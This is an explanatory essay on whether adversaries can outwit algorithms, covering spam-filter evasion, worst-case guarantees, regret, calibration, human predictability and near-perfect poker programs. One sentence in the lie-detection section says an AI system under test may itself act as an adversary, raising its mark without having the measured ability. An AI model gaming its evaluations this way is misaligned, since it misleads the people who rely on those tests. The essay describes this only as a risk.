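# Can a Well-Designed Algorithm Be Outwitted? Adversaries, Lie Detection and Trust in AI

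## What does it mean to outwit an algorithm?

Algorithms sort e-mail, rank web pages, score loan applicants, play poker and flag suspicious statements. Their designers usually collect past cases, fit a rule to them and assume that future cases will be similar. That assumption fails where people profit from the algorithm's mistakes, because they change their behaviour to defeat it. Using the algorithm therefore changes the data it receives. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early attempt at a mathematical treatment of the problem, lists fraud detection, computer intrusion, counter-terrorism and web search among the fields where people adapt in this way.

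Whether a person or a rival program can outwit a well-designed algorithm depends a good deal on the meaning of "outwit" and "well-designed", each of which has more than one sense. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these senses comes from computer security and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

### A filter and a spammer

A common type of spam filter, called naive Bayes, gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that "pills" has weight 4, "free" has weight 3 and the threshold is 2. A message with both words scores 7 and is blocked. If "seminar", "syntax" and "draft" weigh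 −2 each, a spammer who adds all three lowers the score to 1 and gets the message through without changing the sales pitch.

The spammer is an *adversary*, meaning a human or machine agent that gains when the algorithm errs and chooses its behaviour accordingly. A machine can be an adversary without having wishes, as long as its objective gives a higher score when the other algorithm fails. The vocabulary of email also drifts over the years without an adversary. Some filters track this drift, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not allow for changes that depend on the filter itself.

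An *adaptive adversary* studies the particular algorithm it faces and changes its behaviour in response. An adversary who pads every spam message with a page from some novel becomes adaptive by working out which words the filter treats as innocent and padding with those instead. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets the standard for testing defences against such adversaries, which is that the attacker builds the attack after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates two senses of "adaptive", knowing how a defence works and tuning the attack's settings against it, though a capable adversary does both.

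A *best response* is the behaviour that gives an agent the highest net payoff against a given, fixed opponent or rule. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, a spam message that gets through is worth 20 units to the spammer, and each added word subtracts one. His best response is to add the fewest words that bring the message under the filter's threshold, or to leave it unchanged if that would take more than 20. Choosing a best response also depends on understanding the opponent correctly. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) note in *StratFormer*, a study of poker programs, that a player who best-responds to a mistaken model of the opponent can become highly exploitable. Similarly, once the filter's owner retrains it, the words a spammer added to get past the old version may help the new one detect his messages.

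### What decides the contest

Security researchers set out the conditions of a contest in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers these topics, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also includes who goes first and whether the game repeats.

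Whoever commits first gives the other side something to study. If the spammer commits first, for example by writing one program to generate all his messages, the filter's owner can collect a sample and train on it, which Gilmer and colleagues consider a significant advantage for the defender. More often, the owner installs a filter first, and the spammer watches what it blocks before writing his messages. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models this second order and adds the rule that when several responses suit the adversary equally well, the designer should plan for the most harmful one.

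The contest that Dalvi and colleagues simulated between a spammer and a filter shows how much the order of moves matters. A filter trained on unaltered mail missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A new filter built to expect this tactic missed 93, largely because its designers knew the spammer's plan and he had no further move. When the researchers ran more rounds, with the spammer learning afresh each time, the contest never settled. Padding words that worked in one round became signs of spam in the next, fell out of use and then became useful again.

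Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side fully knows the other's costs and that the spammer also knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), but security designers still tend to assume that the adversary is well informed. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, is to assume that the adversary knows how the system works and to keep only something small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A filter's word weights are hard to protect from extraction, because an adversary can learn what he needs with enough queries.

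Lowd and Meek worked out how a spammer could get a message past a filter by testing variations of it. The spammer has a test account behind the filter, one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it lets through. He turns one into the other word by word until the filter's decision changes, which identifies a word that matters. He then looks for a disguise that needs fewer changes, dropping unnecessary ones and replacing two with one, as long as the message still passes. Against a naive Bayes filter, with a list of 1,000 common English words to draw on, the median successful run ended with 34 words changed after about 25,000 queries. Some runs failed at the start because they found no point where the decision changed. Lowd and Meek had already modified the procedure to save queries, and they add that a spammer with knowledge of the field could need considerably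 fewer. A spammer can use a program to send 25,000 e-mails, whereas someone who takes a single lie-detector examination has only one try.

The expense of each attempt also matters, because a weak attack can be profitable if attempts are cheap, and a mediocre filter can be protected if they are expensive. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides each side's payoff into an initial cost, running costs that grow with use, and a reward. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) includes losses from detection, which for an attacker can be the loss of future opportunities. Altering the message also has drawbacks for the attacker, some greater than others. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives a heavier weight to removing a link that the spammer needs readers to click.

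### Strong on average, or guaranteed in the worst case

An algorithm's *average-case performance* is how well it does on the cases it usually receives, and its *worst-case performance* is how well it does on the cases an adversary would choose. Someone who calls a filter well-designed may mean either, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 ordinary messages, 800 of them legitimate and 200 of them spam. It flags 193 of the spam messages and wrongly flags 3 legitimate ones, so it makes ten mistakes and is 99% accurate. A spammer then finds a set of words that lowers the spam score of any of his messages below the filter's threshold, and he sends 200 new messages padded with those words. All 200 pass. The filter is unchanged and still 99% accurate on the first 1,000 messages, but the spammer has no reason to send messages like those, and the filter's accuracy on his new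 ones is 0%.

Average-case and worst-case performance also require different evidence. To estimate average-case performance, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a tester can average the results of a few hundred or a few thousand sampled cases. Measuring worst-case performance requires searching everything the adversary might send, and an exact search is usually infeasible. Random testing is a poor substitute because, if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore often measure something in between. They look for the most damaging version of each ordinary case within a fixed limit on changes, then average the damage. As Gilmer and colleagues observe, this is still an average over starting points, and a real adversary may also be free to choose the starting point.

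A successful attack proves that an algorithm has a weakness, but little can be concluded from a failed one because a better attack may follow. A guarantee needs a mathematical argument that covers every attack the threat model permits, and it doesn't apply to any others. A spam filter proven safe against 20 added words could still fail against 21, or against an advertisement sent as a picture.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

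A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes an algorithm makes. The counts below show how Dalvi and colleagues' first filter classified mail from a linguistics mailing list before any tampering. Spam represents the deceptive cases and legitimate mail the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 387 | 94 | 481 |
| Legitimate mail | 2 | 2,410 | 2,412 |
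| Total | 389 | 2,504 | 2,893 |

The *hit rate* is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, here 387 of 481, or 80.5%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, here 2 of 2,412, or about 0.08%. The designer can accept a lower hit rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message a hundredfold, the filter made one false alarm instead of two and missed 165 spam messages instead of 94.

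The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are deceptive, here 481 of 2,893 messages, or 16.6%. It matters a great deal in mass screening, where deception is rare and false alarms can outnumber hits. A low base rate can also make plain accuracy misleading. The filter classified 96.7% of all messages correctly at first. After the spammer added his words and every spam message got through, it was still right 83.3% of the time, because most mail is legitimate and it passed nearly all of that. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on deceptive cases and the accuracy on honest cases, with 50% as chance. By this measure, the filter fell from 90.2% to 50.0%.

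### Three strengths of "outwit"

Beating an algorithm once may take no skill. The imaginary filter above missed 7 of 200 ordinary spam messages, so a spammer who sends 200 unaltered messages can expect about seven to get through. A single success shows that the algorithm can fail, but it is more interesting when the adversary can predict which message will pass.

The claim that someone beats an algorithm more often than chance is stronger, and it needs a baseline. For the spammer, the baseline is the 3.5% of his mail that gets through undisguised. In a contest with two equally likely outcomes, it is one half. Short runs mislead, because someone who guesses at random wins at least six rounds out of ten about 38% of the time, but at least sixty out of a hundred only about 3% of the time.

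The strongest claim is that an adversary can beat the algorithm reliably at acceptable cost, meaning that the success rate holds up over repeated attempts and the gains exceed the costs. Suppose a spammer earns one cent for each delivered message and spends a tenth of a cent on each one he sends. He makes money if more than 10% of his messages pass. If each blocked message costs him another 0.4 cents, because he has to replace accounts the provider closes, he needs about 36%. Whether a trick is worth using therefore depends on what messages earn and cost, as well as on how often they get past the filter.

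### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, theorists can put a number on the weakness of a strategy. *Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against the strategy than it would win against perfect play. Caen and colleagues write it as

$$\varepsilon(\sigma_i) = v_{-i}\big(BR_{-i}(\sigma_i),\, \sigma_i\big) - v^{*}_{-i}$$

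Here $\sigma_i$ is the strategy of player $i$, a full plan of what to do in every situation, including the probabilities if the player mixes moves. The subscript $-i$ stands for the opponent. $BR_{-i}(\sigma_i)$ is the opponent's best response to that plan, and $v_{-i}(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the opponent's expected payoff from the two strategies. $v^{*}_{-i}$ is the opponent's expected payoff when both sides play perfectly, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. $\varepsilon(\sigma_i)$ is zero for perfect play and positive for anything worse.

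Matching pennies is a small example. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins a penny if the coins match, the other if they differ. Perfect play is to show each side at random half the time, which gives both players an expected profit of zero, so $v^{*}_{-i}$ is zero. If the player who wants a match shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent's best response is always to show tails. This wins an average of 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, a profit of 0.2 pennies per round, so the exploitability of the 60% strategy is 0.2. The opponent must first notice the bias, and Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, stress that randomising one's own moves is easy but recognising a pattern in somebody else's can be arbitrarily hard.

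Exploitability has limits as a measure. Calculating it exactly requires covering the whole tree of possible play, and *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the size of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead train a program to beat one fixed opponent. The program's expected winnings give a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, since a perfect best response would win at least as much. They also note that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best responder beats both every time. The two programs differ in how hard the winning line is to find, so Timbers and colleagues propose looking at how much training the attacker needs. The exploitability formula also does not apply directly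 to the spam contest, which is not zero-sum, because the effort a spammer spends on padding is no gain to the filter's owner.

### The kinds of contest

Games such as chess, Go and poker are the clearest case, because the rules define every legal move and every payoff. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, face adversaries who alter the input but keep the part they need. A spammer, for example, changes the email but keeps the advertisement.

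When an algorithm scores a person, an organisation or a web page, people may *game* the score by changing what the algorithm measures without changing the quality it is meant to measure. A site owner who fills a page with popular search terms is gaming the ranking, but writing a better page is not gaming, even if the ranking rises just as much. Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the broad principle that a metric stops being useful once people optimise for it. Gilmer and colleagues place attacks on classifiers under the same law.

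In lie detection, the adversary is the speaker, and the detector may be a person, an instrument or a program. *Truth bias*, a tendency to judge statements true more often than they are, raises a judge's accuracy on honest statements and lowers it on lies. The same judge can therefore score higher or lower depending on the mix of statements in an experiment, which makes balanced accuracy a safer measure. In tests of AI systems, the adversary may be a developer who wants a high mark, or the system itself, if its training has favoured whatever raises the mark over the ability the test is supposed to measure.

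All of these contests affect *reliance*, which means acting on an algorithm's output. Reliance is well calibrated when it matches how often the output is right under the conditions of use. An office manager who lets the 99% filter delete flagged mail unread may be relying on it sensibly. If she also treats every message that gets through as safe to open, she is applying a figure measured on ordinary mail to messages that somebody may have written to get past the filter.

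## When can an algorithm be guaranteed against being outwitted?

A guarantee against being outwitted has to cover every opponent, including one who knows exactly how the algorithm works. Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which to look for such a guarantee. Suppose an algorithm wins a penny when the two coins match, so each round it has to guess whether the opponent will show heads or tails.

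A deterministic algorithm always makes the same guess after the same history of play. An opponent with a copy of the program can run it on the history so far, see the guess and show the other side, so the algorithm loses every round. A more sophisticated deterministic program would do no better if the opponent had a copy of that too. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a talk on free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an imaginary machine that predicts people's choices perfectly. He accepts that anyone with a copy of the machine could defeat it.

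An algorithm that flips a fair coin doesn't have this weakness. Its coin matches the opponent's half the time, whatever the opponent shows, so an opponent who knows everything about the method except how the coin will land still cannot expect to profit. The algorithm cannot expect to profit either, even against someone who shows heads every time.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a counterpart to the fair coin:

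$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A\, y$$

$A$ is a table of the algorithm's payoffs, with a row for each of its moves and a column for each of the opponent's. The lists $x$ and $y$ give the probabilities that the algorithm and the opponent assign to their rows and columns. On the left, the algorithm commits to its probabilities and the opponent replies with whatever hurts it most. On the right, the opponent commits first. Since the two values are equal, a player who randomises correctly loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in advance, unlike a predictable spam filter, which loses a lot by moving first.

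The theorem guarantees the algorithm a minimum expected payoff, but that minimum may be low. Suppose a security program can watch one of two accounts each night. A thief can take 3 from the first account or 1 from the second, but only if the program is watching the other one. If the program always watches the first account, the thief takes 1 from the second every night. If it watches the first with probability 3/4, the thief expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from the first account and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from the second. No other probability reduces his expected take further. He gains nothing by knowing the program's method, but he still expects to take 0.75 a night.

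The theorem applies only to zero-sum payoffs, which the spam contest does not have. The filter's owner could still calculate a floor by assuming that the spammer only wants to harm her, but she would then be preparing for attacks that no spammer would find worthwhile. The table must also list every move open to the opponent. The figure of 0.75 does not hold if the thief can bribe a clerk to empty both accounts.

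The random draws must also stay secret. Computers usually produce random-looking numbers with a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026), a study of rock-paper-scissors, used Python's standard generator to choose the computer's moves. That is good enough against volunteers at a keyboard, but an opponent who learned the seed could predict the computer's moves and beat it, as with any other deterministic player.

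Randomising can protect a single decision as well as a long series of them. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, imagines a frog that has to cross a road once, knowing only that at most one car will ever pass. If she waits for the car, she may wait for ever. If she plans to cross in the tenth minute unless a car has already come, an adversary who knows her plan sends the car in the tenth minute. But if she picks one of the first 100 minutes at random, the adversary has at most a 1% chance of hitting her.

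Drucker proves that a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the frog knows only that the share of minutes with a car, counted from the start, will keep returning to about 10% or less. She can then make her chance of crossing safely as close to 90% as she likes, using a method that makes her more willing to cross when she has seen fewer cars. She still needs some assumption about the traffic, because no strategy can get her safely through an unbroken stream of cars.

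### Learning while the opponent watches

Minimax play requires the payoff table in advance, and designers seldom have one. *Hedge*, also known as multiplicative weights, needs only a list of options and a record of how each has done. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published it in the 1990s. Suppose a mail provider has ten spam filters and must decide which to follow for each message. Hedge works as follows:

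1. Give each of the $N$ options a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, look up the loss of every option, including those not picked. A loss is a number between 0 and 1, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision.
4. Multiply each option's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. Then go back to step 2.

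*Regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that turned out best. Over $T$ rounds, with a suitable $\eta$, Hedge's expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. When Hedge's expected loss is high, the options that lose make up much of that sum, so the sum shrinks. It can never fall below the weight of the best option, which is $e^{-\eta L^{*}}$ if that option's total loss is $L^{*}$. Hedge therefore cannot lose far more than the best option, because the sum would then fall below this limit. The algebra gives a regret of at most $\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$. The first term comes from starting without knowing which option is best, and the second comes from reacting to individual results that may be noise. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two terms equal and gives the bound.

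With ten filters and 10,000 messages, the bound is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 2.303}$, or about 107 more mistakes than the best filter makes, which is 1.1% of the messages. If the best filter makes 300 mistakes, the provider can expect to make at most 407, without having known at the start which filter to trust. The learning speed $\eta$ is about 0.043 here, so each mistake cuts a filter's weight by roughly 4%. With 1,000 filters, the bound rises only to 186. The bound is proportionally larger when there are fewer messages. With ten filters and 100 messages, it is 10.7 extra mistakes, or more than a tenth of the messages.

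The guarantee does not assume that future messages resemble past ones. An adversary may choose each message with full knowledge of the learner's current weights, as long as he does not know which option the learner will randomly draw next. The guarantee fails if the learner is deterministic. If the options are "heads" and "tails", an opponent who can compute the learner's choices can make it lose all 10,000 rounds. One of the two fixed options must have been right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

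An algorithm can have low regret and still perform terribly. If a spammer finds a disguise that fools all ten filters, Hedge makes a mistake on every message but has no regret, because the best filter does too. Regret also does not account for how an opponent reacts to past moves. It compares the algorithm with the best fixed option on the history that occurred, but a different choice might have led to a different history.

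Suppose a spam filter has a strict and a lenient setting, and a spammer sends much more mail after a lenient day. After a strict day, the strict setting has a loss of 0.2 and the lenient one 0.1. After a lenient day, the losses are 1.0 and 0.9. The lenient setting's loss is 0.1 lower on any given day, so Hedge moves towards it and ends up losing about 0.9 a day. Its regret is close to zero, but keeping the strict setting throughout would have reduced the total loss over 10,000 days from about 9,000 to about 2,000, or 0.2 a day.

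*Policy regret* measures this difference by comparing the algorithm's loss with what a fixed option would have lost if the opponent had been reacting to that option from the start. No algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. An adversary could secretly choose one of the two settings and inflict the maximum loss forever on any algorithm that starts with it, and the algorithm has to make its first choice without knowing which setting that is. The problem is less serious when an opponent forgets after a few rounds, because the algorithm can then keep each option long enough to see how the opponent responds to it.

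### Forecasting against an adversary

A forecaster who gives probabilities may seem harder to catch out, since rain after a 30% forecast doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The usual check is *calibration*, which means that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on for every value used. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) measure miscalibration with a calibration score, the average squared gap between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with that forecast.

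A. P. Dawid and David Oakes showed in the 1980s that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent. An adversary who controls the weather and can compute each forecast in advance can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Each forecast then differs by at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency of rain on days with that forecast, so the calibration score can never fall below 0.25, however long the forecaster learns.

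In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. One of the simpler methods found later tracks how often it has rained after each permitted forecast, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast and on less than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then picks between 40% and 50% at random. Rain makes the record worse if the forecast was 40% and better if it was 50%, and a dry day has the opposite effects. With the right odds, the expected effects nearly cancel in either case, so an adversary who chooses the weather without knowing which forecast will be drawn cannot build up a large error.

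A forecaster can achieve this guarantee without knowing anything about the weather, so calibration is a poor test of expertise. (Alvaro Sandroni later extended the result to a broad class of other tests, as Drucker recounts.) Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right. Another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

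The *Brier score* distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It equals the calibration score plus a *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. A forecaster can always bring the calibration score down to zero in the long run, but reducing the refinement score requires recognising patterns in the weather. If the weather is as random as a fair coin toss, no one can get a Brier score below about 0.25.

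Foster and Hart also prove that a rival can outdo any forecaster who is not calibrated. The rival replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave that figure. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the rival changes the next 70% forecast to 40%. In the long run, the rival's Brier score is better than the forecaster's by the forecaster's full calibration score. The rival needs no weather data beyond the forecaster's record, and the method works even if an adversary chooses both the forecasts and the weather.

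### How predictable people are

The guarantees so far rely on choosing at random. People playing matching pennies in their heads rarely choose randomly, and programs have been exploiting this since the 1950s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a "mind-reading machine" in a 1953 Bell Laboratories memorandum. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains that the machine looks for patterns in how a player responds to earlier results, then predicts the same response when the same situation recurs. If someone has tended to switch sides after a loss, it predicts another switch after the next loss. A similar machine by D. W. Hagelbarger won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53.3%, but random guessing would almost never do so well over so many plays.

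Aaronson's predictor is a small program he wrote for a class at Berkeley. A person types a series of "f"s and "d"s, and the program guesses each key in advance. He says it is "very easy" to write one that is right "about 70% of the time", because people alternate too much and fall into other patterns. When he challenged people to beat his program, it guessed between 70% and 80% of their keys correctly. One student held it to exactly 50% and said that he "just used his free will". Aaronson doesn't say how many people played or how many keys they pressed, so these figures are anecdotal, and the student may have been lucky.

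Aaronson could not beat the program himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. A copy of a predictor is enough to defeat it only if the opponent can carry out the predictor's calculation before each move, and Aaronson was choosing keys unaided. With a second computer running the same code, he could have looked up each guess and pressed the other key.

Much better data on human choices come from a physics experiment. For *Challenging local realism with human choices*, Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) recruited about 100,000 people to generate unpredictable settings for instruments in twelve laboratories. The people played an online game in which they typed 97,347,490 zeros and ones while a learning program tried to predict each digit, and the game rewarded them for being hard to predict. Even so, 52.4% of the digits were zeros, and 64.1% of adjacent pairs consisted of two different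 digits, where a fair coin would give 50%. Always guessing that the next digit would differ from the last would therefore have been right about 64% of the time, which covers most of the gap between 50% and Aaronson's 70%.

Tian and colleagues tested a more elaborate predictor on 30 volunteers, who played matching pennies as a treasure hunt. The program hides a treasure on the left or right, and the player chooses where to dig. The program assumes that people reason to different depths. The simplest player digs where the treasure was last time. A player who thinks one step further expects the program to avoid the spot where he last dug, so he digs on the other side. Each of the next two steps gives another rule, and then the rules repeat. After every round, the program updates its estimates of which rule the player is using and how he tends to change rules after winning or losing.

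Each of the 30 volunteers played two games of 150 rounds, one against this program and one against a program that hid the treasure at random. The order of the games was random, and the volunteers didn't know that the two opponents differed. The predictor finished ahead of 27 volunteers. The random program's average winnings stayed close to zero, as theory predicts.

The 90% is a share of players, and the program's advantage in each round may have been much smaller. A program that wins 56% of rounds would be ahead after 150 rounds about 90% of the time. The volunteers were also not fully adaptive adversaries, because nobody had told them how the program worked or given them time to study it.

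People seem to become a little less predictable when they play each other. Kim and colleagues recorded nine people playing rock-paper-scissors in every possible pairing, three times each, for 300 rounds. This gave 108 matches and 216 sequences of moves. They scored each sequence by how little repeated structure it contained. Most sequences scored below 84, the highest score anyone had reached against a random computer, but a few exceeded it.

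Kim and colleagues suggest that punishing an opponent's habit, for example by playing paper against someone who favours rock, pushes that opponent to vary their moves. In their data, such punishment predicted more varied play afterwards, most clearly when the punished player had been favouring one move. The evidence is weak because all 216 sequences come from the same nine people, and the highest score in a group tends to rise with the number of sequences anyway.

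People also have trouble spotting patterns in an algorithm's play. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an earlier experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could have won about nine rounds in ten.

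| The program's next move depended on | Share of rounds people won |
|---|---:|
| Its own or the player's previous move (four programs) | 57.9–66.5% |
| Whether it had won, lost or tied (two programs) | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| The last result and its own last change of move (one program) | 34.1% |

Chance is 33.3%, so people did well against the simplest rules and did no better than chance against the most complex one. Cross and colleagues then had an AI agent built on a language model play the same programs. The agent had similar difficulties, but when they told it the opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. They conclude that the hard part is probably thinking of the right rule rather than acting on it. If people are limited in the same way, a hint from someone who has read the code could help them more than hundreds of rounds of practice.

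For an algorithm's designer, this means that a pattern that is safe from unaided people may not be safe from a computer. Computers have no general method for recognising patterns either. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on written one after another in binary. Over a long enough stretch, every block of digits appears as often as it would in coin flips, so counting blocks reveals nothing, yet anyone who spots the rule can predict every digit. People can also easily defend themselves against all these predictors by flipping a coin.

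### Exploiting an opponent and staying safe

A machine that only flips coins will never profit from human habits. To profit from them, it has to favour one side, and an opponent who notices can take advantage. Suppose a person shows heads 60% of the time and the machine wins when the coins match. The table gives the machine's expected result in pennies per round.

| Machine shows heads | Against the 60% player | Against a best response |
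|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| 75% | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| 100% | +0.20 | −1.00 |

For each penny of expected gain, the machine could lose five if the person has been setting a trap. Tian and colleagues' program takes this kind of risk. When it calculates with high confidence which rule a player is following, it picks the winning side about 95% of the time and the other side otherwise, partly to make its method harder to work out. An opponent running a copy could see which side the program was more likely to pick and win about 95% of those rounds.

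The choice is less stark in poker, where equilibrium play can profit from an opponent's blunders, though it can still win far less than it could. Caen and colleagues tested their program StratFormer on a six-card form of poker against twelve opponents, each made by distorting equilibrium play in some way. The most reckless opponent had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting). Yet an equilibrium strategy of the kind that computers have found for several forms of poker won almost nothing from any of the twelve. This is because the distortions affected only decisions where equilibrium play mixes between actions, and a player who mixes them in the wrong proportions loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent.

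StratFormer starts from equilibrium play and deviates further the weaker its opponent appears. Against the most reckless opponent, it earned 0.82 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. Its average gain over all twelve opponents was 0.106, but without that one it would have been about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve, all among the milder ones, and it lost an extra 0.05 per hand against an equilibrium player, a result Caen and colleagues describe as near-equilibrium safety. However, all these opponents played fixed strategies, and a small loss to an equilibrium player does not limit how much a best-responding opponent could win.

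Hedge offers a compromise, because its regret bound limits how many more rounds it can expect to lose than the best of its options would. If it plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with "heads" and "tails" as its two options, that limit is about 59 rounds. One of the two options always wins at least half the time, so Hedge can expect to lose no more than 5,059 rounds against any opponent, a net loss of at most 118 pennies. Against the player who shows heads 60% of the time, it can expect to win at least 1,882 of the 2,000 pennies available to someone who knew his habit from the start. Over 100 rounds the guarantee is proportionally weaker, with an expected loss of up to 12 pennies against any opponent and an expected gain of at least about 8 against the 60% player. Hedge with these two options would also fail to exploit a player who simply alternates, since heads and tails each win half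 the time against him. To exploit that pattern, the designer would have to think of adding "the opposite of his last move" as an option.

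## Can the strongest game-playing programs be beaten?

The minimax theorem guarantees that an unexploitable strategy exists for two-player poker, but it gives no practical way to find one in a game of realistic size. Match results do not show how close a program is to perfect play, and one that beats the best human players may still be far from it. For one form of poker, researchers have calculated exactly how far a program falls short. In larger games, they have had to search for weaknesses by building opponents, and some programs have been tested only in matches.

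### A poker program with a computed worst case

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues first presented Cepheus, a program that plays this game almost perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), by the same group, describes the program. Cepheus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two copies of a program play each other and each tracks its regret, much as Hedge does.

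Hedge itself would be impractical here if each option were a complete plan for the game. Even a toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10<sup>86</sup> such plans. CFR instead keeps separate regrets for each decision point, which is defined by everything the player can see: its own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. In each round of learning, the program calculates what each action at that point would have earned, given how both copies currently play. It subtracts what its actual mix of actions earned and adds the result to a running total for that action. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

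Suppose that, with a given hand at a given point in the game, raising has a total of +3, calling +1 and folding −2. In the next round the program raises three times out of four, calls otherwise and never folds. Cepheus uses a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. If folding then turns out to be useful, the program starts folding again at once instead of waiting for the total to climb back from −2.

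The regrets at the separate decision points limit the regret of the whole strategy, so reducing them all reduces the regret for every complete plan. This leads to an equilibrium. Suppose that, after many rounds, neither copy could have won more than an extra 0.001 big blinds per hand by sticking to any single plan. Each copy's best response to the other's average strategy is one such plan, so it would have earned at most 0.001 more than the copy did. Since one copy's winnings are the other's losses, the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 0.002.

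Limit hold'em has about 10<sup>13</sup> decision points even after symmetrical ones are merged, and the calculation took 200 computers 68.5 days. Bowling and colleagues used the final strategy because the average one was more exploitable. The argument about averages doesn't cover the final strategy, so they checked it directly by computing the best response to it over the entire game. A perfect opponent who knows Cepheus's complete strategy can expect to win 0.000986 big blinds per hand.

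To judge whether that is small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, using the best response to Cepheus and never making a mistake. That is 61.32 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over the whole lifetime has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00064$$

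The imaginary opponent's average winnings would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.00105 big blinds per hand, to show with 95% confidence that Cepheus is imperfect. Cepheus's exploitability is just under this, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved. The opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, or roughly 2.4 for each 12-hour day, but would have about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

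### Why match results can mislead

Once they had a nearly perfect player, Bowling and colleagues could compare earlier programs' match results with the amount a best response would win from them. The table gives losses in big blinds per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polaris 2008 | 0.022 | 0.235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 0.019 | 0.441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
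| CFR-BR 2012 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.001 |

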